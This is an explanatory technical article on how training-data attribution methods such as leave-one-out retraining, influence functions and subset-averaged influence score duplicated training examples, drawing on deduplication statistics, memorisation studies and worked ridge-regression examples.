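# How training-data attribution divides credit among duplicated examples

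## Repeated training data and the scores that say which examples mattered

Training-data attribution estimates how much each example in a training set contributed to something the trained model does, such as answering a question, labelling an image or reproducing a passage word for word. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, define an attribution method as a function that takes a test case and a training set and returns a number for each training example. The most direct way to get the number for an example is to delete it, train the model again and see what changes. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, state the underlying idea as a prediction that a model trained without the responsible examples will no longer show the behaviour.

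The more often a passage occurs in the training data, the more readily a language model reproduces it. But if the passage occurs a hundred times, deleting one occurrence leaves ninety-nine, and the retrained model will usually behave much as the old one did. Each occurrence therefore gets an attribution score close to zero, although together they are the reason the model can reproduce the passage. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found both effects in one experiment, reported in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. When they added slightly altered versions of a record to the training data, the model's answers matched the record about five times as closely as they matched unique records, while the record's attribution score was about a third as large.

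Attribution methods part ways at this point. Some give every copy almost nothing, and others divide the joint effect among the copies.

### Copies, near-duplicates and how common they are

The copies of a training example are all its identical occurrences in the training set, including the first. Together they form its copy group, and n is the number of copies in the group, so an example that occurs once has n = 1.

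A near-duplicate differs from the example by less than a stated threshold, and different thresholds give different groups. A good reference point is *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), which treats two documents as near-duplicates if their "edit similarity" is above 0.8. The paper computes this by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) needed to turn one document into the other, dividing by the length of the longer document, and subtracting the result from one. A 100-token page with 15 tokens swapped is therefore a near-duplicate of the original, but one with 25 swapped is not.

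Comparing every pair of documents this way is impractical in a large corpus. Lee and colleagues therefore first picked out likely pairs with MinHash, which reduces each document's set of short word sequences to a compact signature and uses the signatures to estimate how much two sets overlap. They found that 3.04% of the documents in C4, a cleaned crawl of 360 million web pages, were near-duplicates, compared with 13.63% in a corpus of news articles and 0.39% in English Wikipedia. Repeated strings of at least 50 tokens made up 7.18% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% in the news corpus. The creators of both corpora had already tried to remove duplicates.

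The groups vary widely in size. Most of the near-duplicate clusters in C4, about 1.8 million, were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 members and the largest had 250,933. One 61-word sentence about wedding design occurred 61,036 times. Much of the near-duplicate text came from templates in which only the names of places or products changed from page to page.

### What deduplication removes and leaves

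Those figures are out of date, and developers now deduplicate much more thoroughly. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open language models, describes one pipeline in full. After quality filtering, the developers had 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies cut this to 12.8 billion, so two-thirds of the documents were surplus copies. MinHash then removed 23% of the remaining documents, and a last step deleted repeated strings of 500 bytes or more, which made up 14% of the remaining text. The final pool had 9.7 billion documents, a quarter of the starting number. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar sequence, with an edit-distance check after MinHash. Its developers accept some false matches for the sake of speed.

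Much repetition survives deduplication. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), document-level MinHash kept only 16% of the tokens in an educational web corpus, but three further methods still removed between 7% and 21% of what remained, because the surviving documents contained repeated passages. The developers of FineWeb, a large open web corpus, deduplicated each crawl of the web separately, so substantial duplication remains across crawls, as *ManufactuBERT* (2025) points out.

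Word matching misses some repeats. In the Polish corpus of *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a clean transcription of a book and a machine-read scan of an older edition share so little exact wording that MinHash cannot pair them. In a separate check after deduplication, about 6% of sampled documents were at least half contained in some other document.

Translations are an even harder case because whether they act as repeats seems to depend on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradient for each of 1,000 web texts (the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters) with the gradient for its translation into Chinese, French or German. In weak models, the two gradients were often no more alike than those of unrelated texts, but in more capable models they were consistently aligned. A translation may therefore have part of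 the effect of a second copy on a strong model. However, this evidence only covers single updates. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models at the scale where the effect should matter most, and used exact repeats as a stand-in.

Developers also put repetition back on purpose. The Olmo 3 team considered duplicate counts a weak sign of quality, discarded them during deduplication, and then repeated documents that scored well on other measures of quality. Its final training mix has 152 billion tokens of mathematical web pages drawn from a pool of 34.1 billion, or about four and a half passes over the pool. *FineWeb2* (2025) keeps one document from each near-duplicate cluster and uses the cluster's original size to decide how often to repeat that document. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) supplies similar weights for a Portuguese corpus, with a cap on very large clusters because they tend to be spam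 or boilerplate. The number of times a text occurs, n, can therefore differ between the web, the published corpus and the training run, and only the count in training bears on what the model learned.

### How extraction grows with the number of copies

A model has memorised a training text when it can reproduce or predict it better than general knowledge of the language would allow. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the text, usually by prompting it with the text's beginning. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the link between repetition in the training data and extraction the most widely corroborated result in this literature. The shape of that relationship is less settled, partly because researchers have measured different things.

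Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave the standard definition of an extractable string. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if the model reproduces it exactly when prompted with k tokens that directly precede it in the training data, choosing the most likely token at each step. They tested GPT-Neo models of up to 6 billion parameters on sequences from the models' training data, grouped by how often each sequence occurred, from 2 to about 900 times. Each group held 1,000 sequences, and the model had to complete the last 50 tokens of each.

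The extractable fraction rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of occurrences, so each doubling added the same number of percentage points. Going from 2 occurrences to 4, for example, added as much as going from 400 to 800. Extraction was rare at low counts but still occurred.

To test whether the models could have guessed the endings, Carlini and colleagues ran the same prompts through GPT-2, which was trained on a different corpus. It completed about 6% of the sequences, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so guessing explains only a small part of the result. Another concern is that the buckets hold different texts. Text that occurs 800 times online is often boilerplate, which may be easier to learn for reasons unrelated to the count.

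Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found much steeper growth. They generated text from models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, without using training data as prompts, and counted how often known training sequences appeared. A sequence with 10 copies in the training data appeared on average about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one.

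This does not contradict the logarithmic trend. Carlini and colleagues measured the share of texts that pass a test, which cannot exceed 100%. Kandpal and colleagues measured a rate that starts out tiny. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so raising each token's probability by 19% in a 40-token string multiplies the string's probability by about a thousand. The same modest learning per token can therefore produce a steep rise in the rate Kandpal and colleagues measured and a gradual rise in the share Carlini and colleagues measured.

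Newer experiments deal with the worry about different texts by assigning the counts at random. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, after inserting book passages, biographies and test questions 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. One of their measures asks how well the model's loss (its prediction error on a text) separates inserted texts from comparable texts that were left out. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the scores were:

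| Copies inserted | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| Biographies | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For the biographies, each added copy raises the score by about 0.038 between 1 and 4 copies, 0.020 between 4 and 16, and 0.002 between 16 and 64. Copies beyond 64 add nothing. Scores for the book passages rise more slowly at first and fastest between 4 and 16 copies. Some of the flattening at higher copy counts comes from the scale, since no score can exceed 1.0 even if the model's loss keeps falling.

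The number of copies at which memorisation first shows also depends on the measure. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss on Wikipedia passages revealed memorisation at 4 copies, but exact recall began to show only at 16. *Position* (2025) claims that verbatim memorisation of text seen fewer than four times poses no significant privacy or copyright risk. The Hubble results broadly fit this claim for exact reproduction, but the model can still learn from the first few copies, as its accuracy on some benchmark questions rose after a single insertion.

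Memorisation also depends on the size of the corpus and on when the copies appear in training. Wei and colleagues found weaker memorisation at the same copy count when the rest of the corpus was larger, and no memorisation in the final model when all the copies fell in the first quarter of training.

The training objective also affects how memorisation grows with repetition. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained matched 3-billion-parameter models on book excerpts that occurred between 1 and 128 times. With ordinary left-to-right training, extraction grew logarithmically and then levelled off. With fill-in-the-middle training, which cuts each document at random points and moves the middle to the end, extraction grew roughly linearly over the same range, perhaps because each repeat presented the passage in a different arrangement.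 *Apertus* (2025) reports no verbatim memorisation at up to 128 exposures in models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained with a loss that skips some of the tokens.

### The copy curve

All these measurements approximate one function, the copy curve g. For a given example, with the rest of the training set held fixed, g(k) is how well the trained model does on that example when the training data contains k copies of it. Performance could be the probability the model gives the text, the chance that extraction succeeds, or any other measure where higher is better. Because training involves chance, g(k) is best read as an average over training runs.

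None of the studies above traced g for a single text. Carlini and colleagues compared texts that differ in more than their counts. The random assignment in Hubble comes closer, because the average over a bucket then estimates the average of g(k) over texts of that kind.

Two quantities follow from the curve. The single-copy effect is the change from removing one copy and retraining, g(n) − g(n−1), which the literature also calls leave-one-out influence. The group effect is the change from removing every copy and retraining, g(n) − g(0). Suppose a text has four copies and the model's chance of completing it runs as follows:

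g(0) = 0.10, g(1) = 0.60, g(2) = 0.80, g(3) = 0.88, g(4) = 0.90

single-copy effect = g(4) − g(3) = 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02

group effect = g(4) − g(0) = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80

Each of the four copies has a single-copy effect of 0.02. These effects add up to 0.08, a tenth of the four copies' joint effect.

The size of the single-copy effect depends on the shape of the curve. On a logarithmic curve, the tenth copy accounts for under 5% of the climb from one copy to ten. If g is instead the rate of unprompted generation and grows as the cube of the number of copies (a thousandfold rise from one copy to ten), the tenth copy accounts for 27%. The hundredth copy accounts for about 0.2% of the climb from one copy to a hundred on the logarithmic curve, and about 3% on the cubic one. The puzzle is therefore severe for large groups on almost any scale, but mild for small groups measured on a steep one.

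Measuring either effect requires retraining, which takes far too much computation to repeat for every example in a large corpus, and neither effect divides the group effect among the copies. Several other scores address one problem or the other. An influence function estimates, without retraining, the effect of slightly lowering one example's weight in the training loss. Subset-averaged influence compares models whose random training subsets contain the example with models whose subsets lack it, and is called self-influence when the test case is the example itself. Shapley shares and Banzhaf values average what an example adds to many collections of the other data. Trajectory credit sums the improvements made at the training steps where the example was used.

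There is evidence that redundancy makes attribution estimates that use less compute less accurate in practice. Yu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, each stated in 1 to 50 documents, and tested whether attribution methods could find the documents behind a given answer. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents at the top of the ranking fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Plain keyword search performed well throughout. However, the documents were reworded versions of a fact, not copies, and Yu and colleagues attributed much of the failure to averaging scores over all the irrelevant words in a document. Better scoring of individual tokens fixed much of this problem.

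## Removing one copy: why the measured effect is close to zero

Deleting one training example and retraining is the oldest way to measure its influence. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces it to the "case deletion diagnostics" that Cook and Weisberg described in 1982 for statistical models. Scoring all N examples takes N + 1 training runs, one on the full data and one for each deletion. Duplicates reduce that number, because deleting any one of an example's n copies leaves the same data. All n copies therefore have the same single-copy effect, g(n) − g(n−1).

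This effect has an exact formula for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. Ridge regression is far simpler than a language model, but it involves no randomness, and the formula shows which parts of training make the effect small.

### The effect in ridge regression

Suppose the repeated example has features x (a list of numbers) and a target y, and the model predicts the target as x·θ, a sum of the features weighted by coefficients θ. Training picks the θ that minimises the squared errors on the other examples, plus a penalty of strength λ, plus the squared error on the repeated example counted n times:

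Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ·θ)² + λ|θ|² + n(y − x·θ)²

Let θₙ be the solution with n copies of the example, g(n) = x·θₙ its prediction on that example, and rₙ = y − g(n) the remaining error. Suppose r₀ is positive, so the model predicts too low a value without the example. Each added copy then moves the prediction towards y but never past it, so a higher g is better.

At the minimum, the derivative of the whole expression is zero. Putting the other data and the penalty on the left and the copies on the right gives

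A(θₙ − θ₀) = n·rₙ·x, where A = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI

The matrix A is the curvature of the first two terms (I is the identity matrix). It describes how steeply they rise as θ moves away from θ₀, where they are lowest. The left side is therefore the pull of the other data back toward θ₀, and the right side is the combined pull of the copies, each proportional to the remaining error.

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of A, and then by x, turns this into an equation for the prediction:

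g(n) − g(0) = x·(θₙ − θ₀) = n·a·rₙ, where a = x·A⁻¹x

The number a is the example's leverage given the other data. It is large when x points in a direction that the other examples barely cover, and small when many of them resemble x. Textbook leverage also counts the example itself, so for a single copy it equals a/(1+a) and cannot exceed 1, while a has no upper limit.

The remaining error is the original error minus the improvement, so rₙ = r₀ − n·a·rₙ. Solving for rₙ gives rₙ = r₀/(1+na), and the effects follow:

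group effect = g(n) − g(0) = r₀·na / (1+na)

single-copy effect = rₙ₋₁ − rₙ = r₀·a / ((1+na)(1+(n−1)a))

influence function = r₀·a / (1+na)²

In *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, Deng, Tang and Ma (2024) describe deleting an example as moving its weight in the loss from 1 to 0, and the influence function as the slope with respect to that weight at 1. Giving one of n copies the weight w is the same as having n − 1 + w copies, so the influence function for one copy is the slope of the group effect with respect to n.

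The same formulas apply to the model's other predictions. For a test case with features t, t·A⁻¹x replaces the a in each numerator, and the denominators stay the same. So if duplication brings the effect of removing one copy close to zero for the copied text, it shrinks the effect on every other prediction by the same factor.

### One, ten and a hundred copies

Take a = 1 and r₀ = 1, so that the first copy closes half of the gap between prediction and target:

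| Copies (n) | Group effect | Single-copy effect | Influence function | Sum of the n single-copy effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.0091 | 0.0083 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.000099 | 0.000098 | 0.0099 |

With ten copies, the prediction has covered 91% of the distance to the target, but removing one copy moves it back by less than 1% of the full distance. The ten single-copy effects add up to a tenth of the group effect, and with a hundred copies the sum is a hundredth of the group effect. In general, for n copies, the sum is the group effect divided by 1 + (n−1)a.

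For a lone example with this much leverage, the influence function estimates the single-copy effect at half its true value. The estimate improves as copies accumulate, because deleting one of a hundred is a small change, and at n = 100 it is only 1% too low. So in this model, a near-zero influence score for a heavily repeated text is accurate, because retraining without one copy would give nearly the same number.

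The shortfall depends on the product na, so duplication matters less for an example that resembles much of the other data. With a = 0.01, ten copies have a group effect of only 0.091, and their single-copy effects sum to 92% of it. Each single-copy effect is 0.0083, almost the same as the 0.0091 for each of ten copies with a = 1. Two groups with the same number of copies can therefore have nearly equal single-copy effects even when one group's total effect is ten times the other's.

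Near-duplicates enter the formula as part of the other training data. Suppose the example occurs once, but the training set also contains 99 almost identical versions. Those versions lower both its leverage and its starting error from 1 to about 0.01, so the effect of removing it is 0.000099, the same as for one of a hundred exact copies. Meeus and colleagues measured the same kind of drop when they added altered versions of a record.

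The effect of removing one copy also depends on the measure. Attribution studies often score the change in loss, and the squared error with n copies is r₀²/(1+na)². With a = 1 and r₀ = 1, removing one copy raises the squared error by 0.75 when n = 1, by 0.0017 when n = 10 and by 0.000002 when n = 100. For large n, doubling the number of copies cuts the single-copy effect to about a quarter when measured on the prediction and to about an eighth when measured on squared error. The effect on squared error falls faster because changing an already small error changes its square even less.

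### Two causes inside the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method from robust statistics to modern machine learning. Their formula multiplies three things: the gradient of the output being studied, the inverse of the curvature of the whole training loss, and the gradient of the training example's own loss. In the ridge model, these combine into two factors:

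influence function = r₀/(1+na) × a/(1+na)

The first factor is the remaining error rₙ. A training example affects the parameters only through the gradient of its loss, and under squared loss this gradient is proportional to the error. With more copies, the model fits the example better, so each copy's gradient shrinks.

The second factor comes from curvature. Each copy adds xxᵀ to the curvature matrix, which increases the training loss's curvature along x but not in directions perpendicular to x. When one copy loses some weight, the other n − 1 keep the prediction from moving far. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points, and here most of it comes from the identical copies.

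If only the error shrank and the curvature stayed at A, each of the ten copies would score a·rₙ = 0.091, and the scores would add up to the group effect, 0.909. The shrinking error therefore explains why each copy's score falls as the same total is spread over more copies, while the increase in curvature explains why the scores no longer add up to that total.

In *Integrated Influence*, Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) describe the extreme case of the first cause. Under squared loss, an example that the model fits perfectly has an influence score of zero for every test case. They illustrate this with a kernel regression in which one training point lies exactly on the fitted curve, close to the test point. Retraining without that point does not change the curve, because the neighbouring points support the same fit, so the true deletion effect is also zero. They regard this as a defect and propose adding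 up influence along a path from an uninformative dataset to the real one.

In models that output probabilities, the balance between the two causes shifts. Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression contains the probability the model gives the wrong label, which plays the role of the remaining error. This term is close to zero when p, the probability the model gives the right label, is close to 1. In an experiment on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, leaving the term out greatly overstated the influence of many well-fitted training images. The curvature each copy adds is proportional to p(1−p), which also shrinks as p approaches 1, so the stiffening is weaker.

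If the repeated example in the ridge case enters through logistic loss instead, with the resistance of the other data still at a = 1 and even starting odds, ten copies raise p to 0.84 and a hundred raise it to 0.97. On the log-odds scale, the copies' influence scores add up to 42% of the group effect at ten copies and 24% at a hundred, compared with 9% and 1% in ridge regression. Real language models differ from this example in many ways, but it suggests that their scores vanish more slowly on a log-odds scale than in ridge regression.

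Summed influence scores can also underestimate the effect of removing a group of examples that are similar but not duplicates. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained regularised logistic regression models on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups from each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Many of the groups were chosen to contain similar examples, such as ones that shared a feature value. The summed scores were usually too low, sometimes by a lot, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

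This is reassuring for the kinds of groups they tested, but less so for copy groups of very different sizes. In the ridge example with a = 1, the summed influence scores are 0.25 for one copy, 0.083 for ten and 0.0098 for a hundred, while the group effects are 0.50, 0.91 and 0.99, so the scores rank the groups in reverse order. Koh and colleagues proved that good ranking need not hold in general, and that for copies of a single point the possible underestimate grows as regularisation weakens. One correction is to recompute the curvature without the group, which is exact for squared loss.

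### When every copy is decisive

In ridge regression, each copy always adds less than the one before, but other copy curves can have different shapes. Suppose a model learns a text only if at least m copies are present, so that g jumps from 0 to V at m copies. If the training set contains exactly m copies, removing any one of them loses all of V. Each copy then has a single-copy effect of V, and the effects sum to m times the total effect. With m = 5, for example, the copies receive a combined credit of 5V, although their total effect is V. Adding a sixth copy reduces every score to zero, although the model's behaviour stays the same.

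Both cases arise because the group effect is the sum of all n steps on the copy curve, from g(0) to g(1), from g(1) to g(2) and so on, while the single-copy effect is only the last step. Multiplying the last step by n underestimates the group effect if that step is smaller than the average step, and overestimates it if the step is larger. If the curve is a straight line, the single-copy effects add up exactly to the group effect. Duplication therefore produces low scores for copies only where additional copies have diminishing returns.

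A sharp threshold is an extreme case, but on some measures it is plausible that each added copy has a larger effect than the one before. If the rate of unprompted generation rises with the cube of the number of copies, the single-copy effects in a group of ten sum to 2.7 times the effect of removing the whole group. The same models could show strongly diminishing returns on a measure with a ceiling, so a single-copy effect means little unless the measure is specified.

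The effect of a single copy can also rise at first and then fall as copies accumulate. This would happen for a typical passage from a little-read book, since the Hubble scores for such passages rose fastest between 4 and 16 copies.

Influence functions can be badly wrong near a threshold because they take the slope at an example's current weight and extend it in a straight line to zero weight. If performance collapses only once the last copy's weight has fallen by half, the slope at full weight may be zero. The influence function will then estimate no effect, even though retraining without that copy would show an effect as large as V.

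### Telling a small effect from noise

So far, g has been an average over training runs. Two runs on identical data give different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. The effect of removing one copy can easily be smaller than this difference.

Suppose a model has the ridge effects above, with a = 1 and r₀ = 1, but its prediction also varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.05. An auditor trains R models with all the copies and R models with one removed, then compares their average predictions. The standard error of the difference is 0.05 × √(2/R). For the effect to be at least twice its standard error, the auditor needs one run of each kind when n = 1, about 240 when n = 10, and about 2 million when n = 100. Removing all hundred copies would have an obvious effect in a single pair of runs. For large n, the single-copy effect shrinks with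 the square of the number of copies, so the number of runs needed to detect it grows with the fourth power.

Retraining noise is a problem even when much more of the data changes. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained models on many random subsets and separated the variance caused by the choice of subset from the variance caused by retraining. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the retraining variance was 3.43 times the variance between subsets. The ratio was 0.19 for a BERT model on a question-answering dataset and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Deleting a single copy changes far less of the data than drawing a new subset, but the retraining noise stays about the same size.

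This noise makes attribution methods look worse than they are. If λ is now the noise-to-signal ratio and each result is averaged over R runs, the measured correlation between predicted and actual effects is the true correlation divided by √(1 + λ/R). At the CIFAR-10 ratio, a method that predicted the average effects perfectly would score 0.48 with one run per subset, 0.77 with five and 0.92 with twenty. Vary and colleagues show that two runs per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct a method's score for it, though this correction does not give the effect of any particular example.

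Earlier researchers had found that influence functions could not predict the results of leave-one-out retraining, and had taken this as a failure of the method. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to predict the strength of concrete, removed individual examples, and predicted the results by differentiating through the training steps. With single runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. It rose as they averaged over more random seeds, approaching 0.9 with several hundred. Removing an example did affect the outputs, but the effect was tiny compared with the variation between runs.

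The runs on the full and reduced datasets used independent seeds, so the result does not rely on pairing runs. However, it comes from a very small model, which can be retrained hundreds of times with little compute.

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a language model. LoRIF computes influence scores from compressed gradients so that it can handle models with up to 70 billion parameters. Li and colleagues took 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text and picked 50 at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT2-small once on all the sequences and 50 more times, leaving out a different one of the chosen sequences each time, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within a seed, every model had the same initial parameters and the same batches, apart from the missing sequence. This pairing cancels much of the noise that independent runs would add.

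Across 487 test passages, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method of the same type. The 95% intervals, 0.385 to 0.408 and 0.353 to 0.377, do not overlap, but they reflect variation between test passages, not the choice of the 50 deleted sequences or the 50 seeds.

Single deletions clearly produce some signal, but a correlation of 0.4 leaves a lot unexplained, and the experiment cannot separate leftover noise from errors in the scores. The setting also made an effect easier to detect, because each deleted sequence was about a thousandth of the training data and Li and colleagues did not select sequences for being repeated. The effect of deleting one of many copies from a web-scale corpus would be much harder to detect.

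*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the expected leave-one-out score, because it averages over runs, also hides how much an example's effect varies with the course of training. In a one-dimensional regression example from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one training point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions far more variable. Removing a copy of a text near the threshold of memorisation could likewise change how often a training run memorises it, and a single pair of runs would show either a large effect or none.

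More runs will not help if the true effect of removing an example is small because other examples have the same effect on the model. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions via Randomized Experiments* (2022) includes a test with 20 poisoned examples in the CIFAR-10 training data. Only 2 of the 20 were among the 190 examples with the highest influence scores. The researchers then retrained without each poisoned example in turn, and many of the deletions had effects nearly as low as those of correct examples. They trained only one model for each of the 39 deletions, so noise probably affected the comparison. But they concluded that even a more precise estimate of the leave-one-out effect would not have been enough to identify the poisoned examples.

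## Averaging over models trained on random subsets

Deleting one copy from the full training set measures only the last step of the copy curve. Training on less data reveals the earlier steps. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained models on random subsets of a poisoned version of CIFAR-10, in which planted images make the model mislabel a test image. They used subsets of many sizes and recorded how strongly each model preferred the wrong label. Randomly dropping up to half of the training data did not change this preference, so no single example can have had much influence on a model trained on all of it. The preference disappeared when the subsets shrank to somewhere between 50% and 10% of the data.

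Subset-averaged influence measures an example's average effect on models trained on random subsets of the training data. Copies get scores above zero more often with this method, but the size of the scores depends on how much data the experimenter leaves out.

### From leave-one-out to random subsets

The method comes from research on memorisation. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, set out to explain why accurate classifiers fit even odd and mislabelled training examples. The explanation is that a rare example may be the only one of its kind in the training data, and a model that ignores such examples will do worse on similar cases later. The argument needed a definition of memorising a label:

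memorisation of example i = P(correct on i after training on S) − P(correct on i after training on S without i)

S is the training set, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. This is strict leave-one-out, so for a repeated example it measures how removing one copy affects the model's prediction on that example. It suits an argument about examples that occur once.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, wanted to measure memorisation in real image datasets. Estimating one example's value to within a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 100 training runs, so a dataset of 50,000 images would need about 5 million. They instead trained 2,000 to 4,000 models per dataset, each on a random 70% of the images, and reused all the models for every image. For a given image, some of the models have seen it and the others have not, and the score is the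 difference between the two averages:

subset-averaged influence of x on z = average performance on z of models trained with x − average performance on z of models trained without x

When z is x itself, this is self-influence. Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a compromise, because larger subsets bring the score closer to leave-one-out but leave fewer models trained without a given image. They describe their estimates as essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out values. That is plausible for unique examples, but the two can differ greatly for copies.

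In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the method to text and measured performance as the share of tokens a model predicts correctly. They defined counterfactual memorization in terms of random subsets instead of using them to approximate leave-one-out.

Later papers use the name "counterfactual memorisation" for both the leave-one-out score and the average over subsets. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines the score by leave-one-out. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) states the subset definition, but computes the score for each of 50 passages by training a separate 124-million-parameter GPT-2 without that passage. The two definitions may give similar scores for unique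 text, but for repeated text the choice between them can determine whether the score is zero.

### What copies do to the score

Suppose an example has n copies, and every item in the training data enters a subset independently with probability r, the inclusion rate. Choose one copy and let K be the number of the other n − 1 copies that are in the subset. K is random, with an average of r(n−1), and its distribution is the same whether or not the chosen copy is present. Models trained with the chosen copy therefore have K + 1 copies, and models trained without it have K:

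score = average of g(K+1) − g(K) = Σ P(K = k) × [g(k+1) − g(k)], for k from 0 to n − 1

Here g is also averaged over random subsets of the other data, so it is the copy curve for models trained on a fraction r of the corpus. Feldman and Zhang, like Zhang et al., used subsets of fixed or nearly fixed size, which changes the formula very little when the dataset is large.

The subset average spreads its weight over all n steps of the curve, with most of the weight on steps where about r(n−1) other copies are already present.

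Take the text with four copies whose completion rate rose from 0.10 to 0.60, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90. The steps are 0.50, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. With r = 0.5, the chance that 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the other copies are present is 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so each copy scores

0.50 × 1/8 + 0.20 × 3/8 + 0.08 × 3/8 + 0.02 × 1/8 = 0.17

This is more than eight times the single-copy effect of 0.02. Each copy scores 0.31 with r = 0.25 and 0.09 with r = 0.7.

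The four scores add up to 1.23 at r = 0.25, 0.68 at r = 0.5 and 0.37 at r = 0.7, so they do not divide up the group effect, which is 0.80 here. In general, their sum is the slope of expected performance with respect to the copies' inclusion rate, so it exceeds the group effect where performance is rising steeply and falls below it where performance has levelled off.

The dependence on r is most extreme when a single copy is enough to teach the text, so that g jumps from 0 to V at the first copy. The chosen copy then makes a difference only if the subset contains none of the others:

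score = V × (1−r)ⁿ⁻¹

With ten copies and V = 1, the score is 0.075 at r = 0.25 and 0.002 at r = 0.5. Two experimenters who differ only in their choice of r would therefore report scores that differ by a factor of 38. The next table adds two other copy curves for ten copies, the ridge regression curve with a = 1 and a curve that jumps from 0 to 1 at the fifth copy.

| Copy curve | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 1 (leave-one-out) |
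|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy is enough | 0.075 | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| Ridge curve, a = 1 | 0.117 | 0.036 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| Five copies needed | 0.117 | 0.246 | 0.074 | 0 |

A lower inclusion rate does not always give copies a higher score. When the model needs five copies, a given copy matters only if exactly four of the other nine are present, which is most likely when r is 4/9. The table also uses the same curve in every column, but in practice the curve changes with r, because removing more of the other data makes a text harder to predict without its copies.

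Low scores for individual copies also do not imply a low joint effect. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that if a set of examples has very low memorisation scores, the model does not need to change to remove the set's influence. This holds in their illustration, where the set contains two circles and several other circles stay in the training data, but it fails if the set contains every copy of an example.

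### Choosing the inclusion rate

*Datamodels* (2022), which predicts a model's output from the list of training images it saw, illustrates the effect of subset size with an ordinary photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If the subsets are nearly as large as the full dataset, they all contain plenty of similar photographs, and the model always classifies the plane correctly. No single training image then receives much weight, even if the similar photographs together have a large effect. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out whole groups of similar images, so the members of a group receive weight for its effect.

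Small subsets make attribution harder when a prediction depends on only a few unusual images, because most subsets lack those images and their effect is hard to separate from that of everything else that is missing. *Datamodels* therefore suggests using larger subsets for predictions that depend on smaller groups of images. In its image experiments, lowering the fraction of data in each subset spread the weights over larger groups of similar images. But the paper offers no theory for choosing the fraction, and no single fraction can suit a corpus in which some texts occur twice and others 60,000 times.

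Lin and colleagues draw a new rate for each subset from a range of values rather than using one rate throughout. If the rate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average effect is the Shapley share. At a fixed rate of 0.5, every subset is equally likely, and the average effect is the Banzhaf value as *Data Banzhaf* (2022) defines it.

The inclusion rate can also affect conclusions that don't seem to involve duplicates. Feldman and Zhang looked for training images that strongly influenced a test image, with an influence of at least 0.15. In ImageNet, they found 1,462 test images influenced this way, of which 1,298 had only one such training image. They took this as support for Feldman's explanation of memorisation.

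But suppose a test image has several near-identical counterparts in the training data, any one of which is enough for a correct answer. At an inclusion rate of 0.7, two counterparts would each have an influence of at most 0.3, and three would each have at most 0.09. A test image with three or more interchangeable counterparts would therefore not be counted. It is unclear how many such images there are, but the method is biased toward finding training examples without near-duplicates.

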